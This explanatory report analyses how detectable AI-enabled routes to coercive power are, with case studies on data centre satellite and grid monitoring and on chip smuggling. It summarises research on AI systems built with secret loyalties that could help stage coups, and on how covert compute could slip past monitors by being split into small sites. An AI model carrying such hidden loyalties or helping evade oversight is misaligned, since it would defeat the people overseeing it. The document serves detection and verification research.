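# How detectable are the different routes to AI-enabled coercive power?

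## Coercive power, and what it means to detect it early

Coercive power is the ability to make others comply by force, by threat, or by control of something they cannot do without. Armies and police forces have it, and so does a town's only water supplier. AI can take over work that anyone seeking such power used to need a large staff to do, such as planning, programming, piloting and persuading. Building coercive power leaves traces, and how visible they are depends a good deal on the route.

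AI opens or widens four routes to coercive power. A company can amass computing power until a country's banks and ministries run on its machines, then threaten to cut them off. A general can produce autonomous weapons, such as ten thousand armed drones, and use them without needing pilots' consent. A government can run influence operations with thousands of fake accounts to put its own candidate in charge of a neighbour's police and army. An investor can buy up a grid operator's debts and threaten to call them in unless the board obeys. This last route is financial capture, which means gaining enough control over firms, markets or officials through ownership, debt or payments to compel them.

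Influence operations fit the definition least neatly. Persuading voters compels nobody, and the coercion starts only once the winner commands something that does.

Computing power is the easiest of the four to count. Analysts state it in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A thousand chips that each do twice the work of an H100 count as 2,000. The unit is a convenient approximation, because two chips with the same raw arithmetic speed can differ in memory or in how fast they exchange data. Estimates of the same data centre's computing power may therefore vary depending on which specification the analyst uses.

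### Fewer helpers, fewer leaks

A plotter needs other people's help, and those people are the most likely to give the plot away. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, starts from this dependence. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can expose the plot or refuse to take part. Building a serious military force is therefore "inherently slow and visible" today, and a government would notice a private army long before that army could challenge the national one.

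According to the report, AI more capable than top human experts would undo this. Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey one person. Developers could build in secret loyalties to someone outside the chain of command. A few executives or officials could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into networks, without a human workforce that might blow the whistle.

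Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, illustrates how many people coercive power used to require with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak. By contrast, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the systems that AI companies run in-house, describes a hypothetical case in which one executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model.

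A plan is easier to keep secret when fewer people know of it. As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the rest. If 1,000 people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 people it is 37%, and with 10 it is 90%. Real conspirators do not act independently, because they watch one another and one defection can set off more, but a plan that ten people know is still far more likely to stay secret than one that a thousand know.

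The force itself doesn't have to be large either. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how a minority can win. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, he said, so a coup succeeds once most of them believe that it already has. Davidson thought it would be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. A monitor who waits for an army-sized build-up may therefore detect the threat too late.

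The main doubt, which Davidson himself raised with Filan, is whether a coup could really do without human helpers. A modern military would contain hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company that wanted hidden control would have to build it into all of them without being caught by the contractors who review the designs or the officers who already look for foreign tampering. If a laboratory asked its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the request would soon backfire because staff would talk. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up".

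This doubt weakens the forecast more than the mechanism. As long as laboratories and armies employ people, those people can still leak information, and the report itself placed the capabilities it warned about well beyond the AI of April 2025. But if the argument is right, monitors will gradually lose their human sources, starting with those in the organisations that automate fastest.

A second reason for doubt is that rivals catch up. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos, predicts that competitors and eventually openly available models will gain comparable abilities. Hadshar likewise lists a wider spread of equally powerful AI as a reason power might stay distributed. This spread would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also shrink the group needed for a damaging attack,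 as the forum post points out, and so give monitors more small groups to watch.

### What a monitor can learn, and when it is early

A monitor may learn that something exists, who controls it, or what it is for without learning the other two. A satellite photograph can show that a data center exists, but not who rents the computers inside. The company register may list a front man instead of the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm. Even after identifying the tenant, a monitor may not be able to tell whether the computers are used to design medicines or missiles.

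Whether a system's existence, control or purpose stays hidden depends on who is building it. Davidson told Filan that a president who gathers control over military AI does so openly, claiming a legitimate reason at each step. The public then knows that the system exists and who controls it, and the dispute is about its purpose. With a secretly loyal system, people know that it exists but are wrong about who controls it. Purpose is generally the hardest of the three to establish, because intentions have no signature (an observable trace such as heat, power use, customs records or the behaviour of an account).

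Detection is early if warning time (W) is longer than response time (R). Warning time runs from detection to the moment the capability can be used. Response time includes confirming the signal, agreeing on a measure and waiting for it to take effect. Suppose a weapons plant needs 14 months from the start of construction to a usable stockpile, and an analyst spots it in month 4, so W is 10 months. If confirmation takes two months, agreeing on sanctions takes three, and the sanctions take another four to work, R is 9 months and the response takes effect with a month to spare. If the analyst had spotted the plant in month 6, W would have been 8 months and the same response would have come a month too late. W is negative when detection comes after the capability is ready.

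AI may shrink this margin. Forethought expects advanced systems to do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That would shorten W, while parliaments and courts would still take as long to act as they do now.

### How nuclear inspectors define it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, defines "early" with a set of numbers. The first in its safeguards glossary is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

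Next comes conversion time, the time it takes to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

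These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the workshops exist, technicians have rehearsed the process and every non-nuclear part of the bomb is ready, and they exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly. Conversion time is therefore close to the shortest warning inspectors could get, and it determines how often they must inspect. If they came once a year, a state that removed plutonium metal the day after a visit could finish making the bomb parts about fifty weeks before the next inspection.

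The inspection goal for a facility therefore has two components. The quantity component requires inspectors to do enough to conclude that no significant quantity went missing over an accounting period, including through small thefts that add up. The timeliness component requires them to check often enough to show that nobody took a significant quantity all at once during the year.

The agency also sets a target detection probability for each state in internal planning documents. This is the chance that its checks will notice the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The agency does not require every check to be certain to succeed. In one of the glossary's examples, inspectors examine fresh fuel with a 50% chance of catching a gross defect, such as a dummy in place of a fuel assembly. Four independent checks of that quality would catch it 94% of the time. A state considering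 diversion faces the combined probability, and one of the system's stated aims is to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards agreements also avoid the problem of proving purpose. They count removing nuclear material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors need only show that material is unaccounted for, without proving that anyone wants a bomb.

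Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found a mixed record for the older system, which concentrated on the sites that states declared. It repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, though every programme the inspectors missed came to light by other means or ended before it produced a bomb. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker counted no known major failure of this stronger system, but the count excludes any violation that nobody has found, and there have been few attempts to test the system against. To find secret sites, inspectors also rely on tips that national intelligence services choose to give them.

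Nuclear safeguards coverage remains partial. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that year, and 137 of those also had an additional protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

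Baker thinks much of this could carry over to the large stocks of specialised chips that companies use to train AI, provided engineers first develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing the data on them, and governments start with a modest system they can expand. I find that plausible for computing power but for little else.

Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips can at least be counted, but no agreed number of H100-equivalents serves as a threshold the way 8 kilograms of plutonium does. Influence operations and financial capture involve no physical material to measure.

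### The false-alarm problem

A false alarm flags an innocent activity as the one a monitor is looking for. When that activity is rare, false alarms outnumber true ones even if the test is good.

Suppose 5 of 10,000 organisations are building a dangerous capability, and a test catches 90% of the builders but wrongly flags 5% of the other organisations. On average, it flags 4.5 builders and about 500 innocent organisations. Only 0.9% of the flags (4.5 out of 504) are correct, so if an agency raided every flagged organisation, more than 99% of its raids would hit innocent ones.

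The remedy is a second test, applied only to those whom the first one flagged. If it is equally good and independent of the first, the picture changes quickly:

| Tests failed | Builders flagged | Innocent organisations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two | 4.1 | 25 | 14% |
| Three | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

Each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 18, the ratio of 90% to 5%. But each test also misses some builders, and after three tests the monitor has lost, on average, more than one of the five. Each test takes time too, which lengthens R. Independent tests are also hard to find. If two tests both respond to heavy electricity use, an innocent aluminium smelter will fail both.

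Narrowing the list of organisations before testing helps as much as improving the test. Suppose sales records show that only 200 of the 10,000 organisations own enough chips to matter, and that all 5 builders are among them. A single test of the same quality then produces 4.5 true flags and about 10 false ones, so nearly a third of the flags are correct.

### Who does the looking

Intelligence means using agents, intercepted messages and satellites to collect and analyze information that others have not volunteered. Open-source intelligence uses public or purchasable material such as commercial satellite images, building permits, trade data and news. Intelligence can cover places that do not admit inspectors, but the information collected there is often incomplete.

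Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They slow the buyer down and create records in which a monitor may spot diversion, the movement of a controlled good to a buyer or place its licence did not cover.

In an audit, someone outside an organisation's chain of command examines its systems or records. Auditors have the best chance of learning what a capability is for, if they get enough access. Forethought wants AI companies to open their models and training data to auditors, and to disclose who uses their computing power, how much they use, and for what.

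A monitoring gap exists where none of these instruments has the position, legal power or funding to detect an activity. Past cases are the best guide to where the gaps lie. These include cases that involved no AI and no attempt to seize power, because a hidden stake or a smuggled part tests a monitor's ability to detect things just as well. The same questions apply to each case: what did someone build, what traces did it leave, who noticed, when, and what did they miss?

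## Data centres seen from space and on the power grid

Satellites can usually photograph the cooling equipment of AI data centres. Almost all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. The research institute Epoch AI used such images to build a public catalogue of large AI data centres. The catalogue opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later it listed 96 sites, the largest with more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that insiders already have figures like these, but many other people do not.

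Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered 46% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch estimates the world total from chip sales.

### From a news story to a chip count

The search for a data centre usually begins with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or someone else's database, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For example, Epoch's researchers learned from the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it as Amazon's because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

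To tell a data centre from a warehouse or a factory, Epoch's researchers look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. Permit applications add details that images can't show. American builders normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address, the owner and sometimes the blueprints. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so they are good for dating when land was cleared and roofs were built. To count fans, Epoch buys sharper images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

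The fans matter because they lead to an estimate of power. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

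Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. The power needed per chip is higher than the chip's own rating because memory, networking and other hardware also draw power. In September 2024 the Colossus data centre in Memphis had 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, or about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) for each 700-watt chip. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a building holds, so it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then converts the chips' combined peak speed into H100-equivalents.

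Epoch calculates that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW for a site, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where one was available, but this range overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same cases. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

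Company filings are a tougher check on estimates made from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers a newer and larger site in the Memphis area. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers there, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX, which owns the site, said in a stock-market filing that the first cluster of chips there was about 210 MW.

The 46% coverage figure is limited evidence of how well outsiders could find secret sites. Most builders in the catalogue announced their projects or applied for permits, so the figure mainly shows how well outsiders can measure an industry that mostly isn't hiding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* judges commercial satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, but they are better for checking claims. For example, in April 2025 the Emirati company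 Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

The other 54% is not necessarily secret. Epoch thinks it has missed many sites below 100 MW, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

### Colossus: a few months' warning

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre so fast that even an alert monitor would have had little notice. According to the newsletter *The Factory That Changed Everything*, Phoenix LLC bought a factory site in Memphis for $35 million in December 2023 without announcing it. Epoch dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024. The public announcement came on 5 June. By 11 August the site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents, and by 2 September it had 100,000, more than any other AI data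 centre in the world. The building work took 122 days, while comparable clusters took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

The company saved time by converting a closed Electrolux factory, which also removed the usual early signs of land clearing and roof construction. A monitor who recognised what the road was for on the day it appeared would have had 131 days before Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. One who learned of the project from the announcement would have had 89 days. A response that took nine months would have been too late in either case. Delay also means facing a larger opponent. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened.

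The site's gas turbines caused a separate dispute. The local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in 35 turbines without air permits. In January 2025, months after the site opened, it applied for permits for 15 of them, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were turned on and that xAI was storing the others there, according to PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok is at the centre of an*.

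The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit group, commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera. The images from April 2025 showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines, which indicated that they were running, something an ordinary photograph could not show. In the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, one of its lawyers accused xAI of having "essentially built a power plant" without oversight. The images came seven months after Colossus had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, so they would have been far too late as a warning about computing power.

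The publicity had some effect. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it got permission for 15. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October. But Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the law center, complained in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that the local health department had never stepped in, as his colleagues had hoped it would.

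Detection had less effect across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2. The US Environmental Protection Agency made clear on 15 January 2026 that such turbines need permits, but DroneXL (2026) reported that thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running. Mississippi's regulator regarded them as portable equipment, exempt under state law. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then sued xAI over 27 turbines. The turbines were public knowledge by then, but the authorities still disagreed about whether xAI had to switch them off.

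### Horinger: a slower build in a less open country

Outsiders had twenty months to watch the Chinese company Huawei build its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, five times as long as the road gave them at Colossus. Land clearing began on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first AI building was running by 11 June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used cooling equipment to judge which buildings were likely to hold powerful AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye thought they were unlikely to hold such chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

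Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the computers were on. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured ghost images around them, which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and a turning blade moves in between. From signs like these, they concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

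Converting megawatts to chips was less certain. Epoch multiplied the cooling estimate by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which left 170 MW for the three working buildings. It then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips would have reached the racks four months later. It arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the 910B model. Together they equal 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2.

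Even the top of that interval is only an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2, so the estimate shows that Horinger is far behind the largest American site. But it would be too imprecise for enforcing a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the true figure could be above or below that limit.

Nobody could have settled the matter by hiring a plane, as the campaigners did in Memphis, because a state can close its airspace. Thermal satellites might help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect infrared images to reveal data centres in use, because chips that are running and being cooled all day may keep a building within a narrow temperature range. The British company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it can take thermal images from orbit, day or night, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which is fine enough to pick out a large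 building but much too coarse to count its cooling fans.

### How the signature fades with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. It focuses on cooling equipment, the feature that best distinguishes data centres from other buildings.

| Computing power | Electricity for the chips | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
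|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Outdoor units on a 12-metre shipping container | Much like ordinary air conditioning |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a group of towers on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. A container-sized data centre has no distinctive features visible from outside.

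The smaller the data centre being sought, the more innocent sites there are to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of commercial customers have a load of around 0.1 MW.

The 10 MW limit rests on a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones, but there were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies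 may be able to find smaller sites.

These limits also assume that builders are not trying to hide their facilities. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors cannot fully rule out even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

Chip production limits how much computing power hidden data centres could have. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, perhaps including some that smugglers diverted. A million chips would still fill one of the largest data centres in the world, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest adding whistleblower programmes to the physical searches for hidden sites.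 Scher and Thiergart list methods already used elsewhere to detect underground construction.

### Finding small sites from their electricity

Small sites matter because a developer can split one training run among many of them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges updates with the others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether American grid data could expose sites with as few as 16 H100s, the registration threshold in one draft treaty.

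An H100 server uses about 1 kW per chip, so 16 chips draw about 16 kW. Cooling adds roughly 60%, so the site draws about 26 kW day and night. An average American household uses 1.2 kW.

An AI site on its own commercial meter stands out because it uses a lot of electricity and uses it constantly. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Most businesses also use far less electricity at night than during the day. Their load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) is typically about 0.5, compared with close to 1 for an AI site running around the clock.

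It is less clear how many innocent buildings would look the same. Parshall examined 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, and six of them had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, a search would raise about 7,000 false alarms. A computer model of the national building stock suggests only about 15. Both figures are uncertain, because the metered buildings were not a representative sample and the model may leave out unusual buildings that exist in reality. Even 7,000 visits would be feasible, since the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

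Parshall also tried to recognise the pulse of a training run further up the grid, on the feeder lines that carry electricity from substations to neighbourhoods. The pulse was often detectable, but many other things caused false alarms. At one false alarm a day per line, the country's 200,000 feeders would produce six million a month.

Searching customers' meter data also affects people who have nothing to do with AI. Sacramento's municipal utility sent lists of high-consumption addresses to police 90 times to help find cannabis growers, and was sued over it. By 2023 it was flagging any home that averaged more than about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what a 16-chip site draws.

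Grid data cannot single out a site that sits behind the meter of a larger customer, such as a factory, whose own consumption masks it. Inspectors then have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could mask 16 chips. But inspectors don't need to find every site in a covert network, because one is enough to expose the training run. If the run uses S sites among N possible hosts, and a visit always finds a site that is there, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

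visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S))

A training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, spread over two years, would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each. The formula gives about 5,300 visits, or about 2,650 a year.

| Size of training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if half the visits miss the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
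| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

The method works best against large runs, because they use more sites and so give inspectors more chances to detect them. The strictest treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size would need only two sites, and by the same formula inspectors would need to make about 90,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes. These numbers also assume that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they don't, the number of visits needed for a run of 10^26 operations rises from 2,649 to 6,748 a year.

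A large network also needs human helpers again. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician's visit about once a year, so 131 sites would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment.

Parshall's calculations apply to a government that is searching its own territory and trusts its own meters. They give little indication of what that government could learn inside a rival country, and they don't cover sites that generate their own electricity off the grid.

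### The power thieves of British Columbia

A Canadian utility has searched for thousands of hidden loads of about this size. The case tests whether a grid operator can find people who are trying to hide their electricity use, although it involved no AI and no attempt to gain coercive power.

Cannabis growers in British Columbia ran banks of 1,000-watt lamps for 12 to 18 hours a day, and many stole the electricity. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, put the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and later at 850, which cost about $105 million a year. Police recorded about 36 lamps at a typical site that stole power. Parshall estimates from this that lighting alone drew an average of 20 to 32 kW per site, and that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing at the peak. If fans and cooling used as much power as they do in an American model, each site drew more and there were fewer of them, perhaps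 1,200 to 1,700. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010.

In 2010 the province required a system that could estimate how much electricity was going to unknown, unmetered loads, and where they were. BC Hydro chose an energy balance, in which it measures the electricity entering a feeder, then subtracts what customers' meters record and what the wires normally lose. A large remainder suggests that someone on that feeder is stealing electricity. The utility first planned 30,000 measuring devices but decided that about 9,000 would be enough, and by December 2015 it had 9,116 across 1,482 feeders.

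BC Hydro credited its smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80%, a figure that an opposition critic disputed. The energy balance itself accounts for little of this drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the utility only began feeding data from the grid devices into its theft detection in October 2014. Early detection relied mostly on smart meters and on analysis of individual meters and transformers. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendix containing these details, though the appendix cites BC Hydro's own filings for the main figures.

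The BC Hydro precedent is encouraging about the size of load a utility can find, but less so about motive and speed. BC Hydro had a reason to look because it was losing money to thieves. An AI site that paid its bills would not show up as a loss in an energy balance, so the utility would have no reason to look for it unless a regulator ordered a search. The search would also need to be prepared in advance, because BC Hydro took five years after the regulation to get its full set of devices in place, and Parshall wants inspectors to catch a covert training run within two.

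China's 2021 campaign against cryptocurrency mining was a harder test, because many miners stayed and hid. The authorities searched for unusual electricity use and traced miners through their internet traffic. Yet that September, China still accounted for 22.3% of the computing power behind Bitcoin, according to Cambridge data that Parshall cites.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing power at Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes that it began using it on 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June showed new solar panels next to the building but no major change to the data centre since February. The use of over 200,000 chips had passed from one AI company to a competitor, and outsiders knew only because the companies had announced it. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business all currently use Colossus 2, and counting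 its cooling units does not reveal how they share the chips. Epoch notes that such arrangements are often secret.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can separate AI data centres from other kinds, although Cottier and Bye took the dense cooling at Horinger as a strong hint of AI use. Electricity readings can help separate training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who found that the two use power in different patterns. But a company that trains a model to steer drones may use electricity in the same pattern as one that trains a model to answer customers' emails, so finding out a model's purpose would take auditors inside the company.

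## AI chips diverted to China: Megaspeed and Supermicro

Unlike satellite images, sales and export records can show who bought the chips in a data centre. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. Smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Two of the publicly known cases account for most of the chips involved. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the other concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The accusations are about export law, not an attempt to seize power, but the cases test whether monitors can track computing power after a company has sold it.

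### From designer to user

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. An American company such as Nvidia designs it, and a factory abroad makes it. A server maker then builds it into a machine, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. American police also have a harder time noticing a diversion or stepping in because the factories are abroad.

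BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own admissions to look for diversion. It also makes end-use checks, in which agents visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Each of these methods covers only part of the route the goods take.

| Step | What BIS can learn | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sells to a server maker | The designer's sales records, if BIS asks for them | Who will use the chips |
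| Server maker or distributor exports the servers | The named buyer, if the sale needs a licence; customs data | The real buyer, if the named one is a front |
| Reseller sells them on | Customs data, if the servers cross another border; tips | A resale within one country |
| User installs them | Whether they are there on the day of an end-use check | Where they go afterwards, and who rents them |

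A licence application is especially useful because BIS sees it before the chips leave. But until November 2026, companies could ship advanced chips to a Singaporean firm without a licence. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS could not reliably tell where chips ended up after the first export.

Site inspections can fail to detect diversion when they are meant to check something else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a $120 million order that a broker, known only as William, arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the site, but they were there to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted.

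American agents sometimes track shipments by hiding devices in servers from Dell and Supermicro, according to a Reuters investigation described in Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). They do this only with selected shipments that they are already investigating, so the trackers help confirm suspicions but not find new suspects.

### Megaspeed: noticed early, stopped late

Megaspeed rents out AI chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect that it diverted some of its chips to China. The timeline below draws mainly on a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) and on an interview with Chris McGuire, a specialist in China and technology, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

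| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Commerce Department blocks sales of advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. |
| November 2023 | Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transfers Megaspeed to a newly registered Singaporean company. Four days after that, Megaspeed becomes a certified Nvidia cloud provider. |
| End of 2023 | Megaspeed has $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. |
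| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation. |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, its chief executive. |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed's imports since its founding reach at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. |
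| November 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. |
| December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies to Congress. |

The November 2023 transfer mattered because the new rule depended on where a buyer was headquartered. On paper Megaspeed was now Singaporean, so suppliers could send it chips without a licence. McGuire doubts that Nvidia should have accepted this at face value. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data centre. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba to become its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips.

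Megaspeed went on to import chips worth about 140 times its assets at the end of 2023. Anyone with its accounts and the customs data could have noticed the mismatch. But such a mismatch would be a poor test for diversion by itself, because an honest new cloud company may also borrow heavily to buy chips before it has much business.

The stronger evidence is that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers and found the equivalent of some 86,000 chips, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Most of the missing chips seem to be newer models, so Epoch AI estimates that they match 111,000 H100s in computing power and are worth about $1.7 billion.

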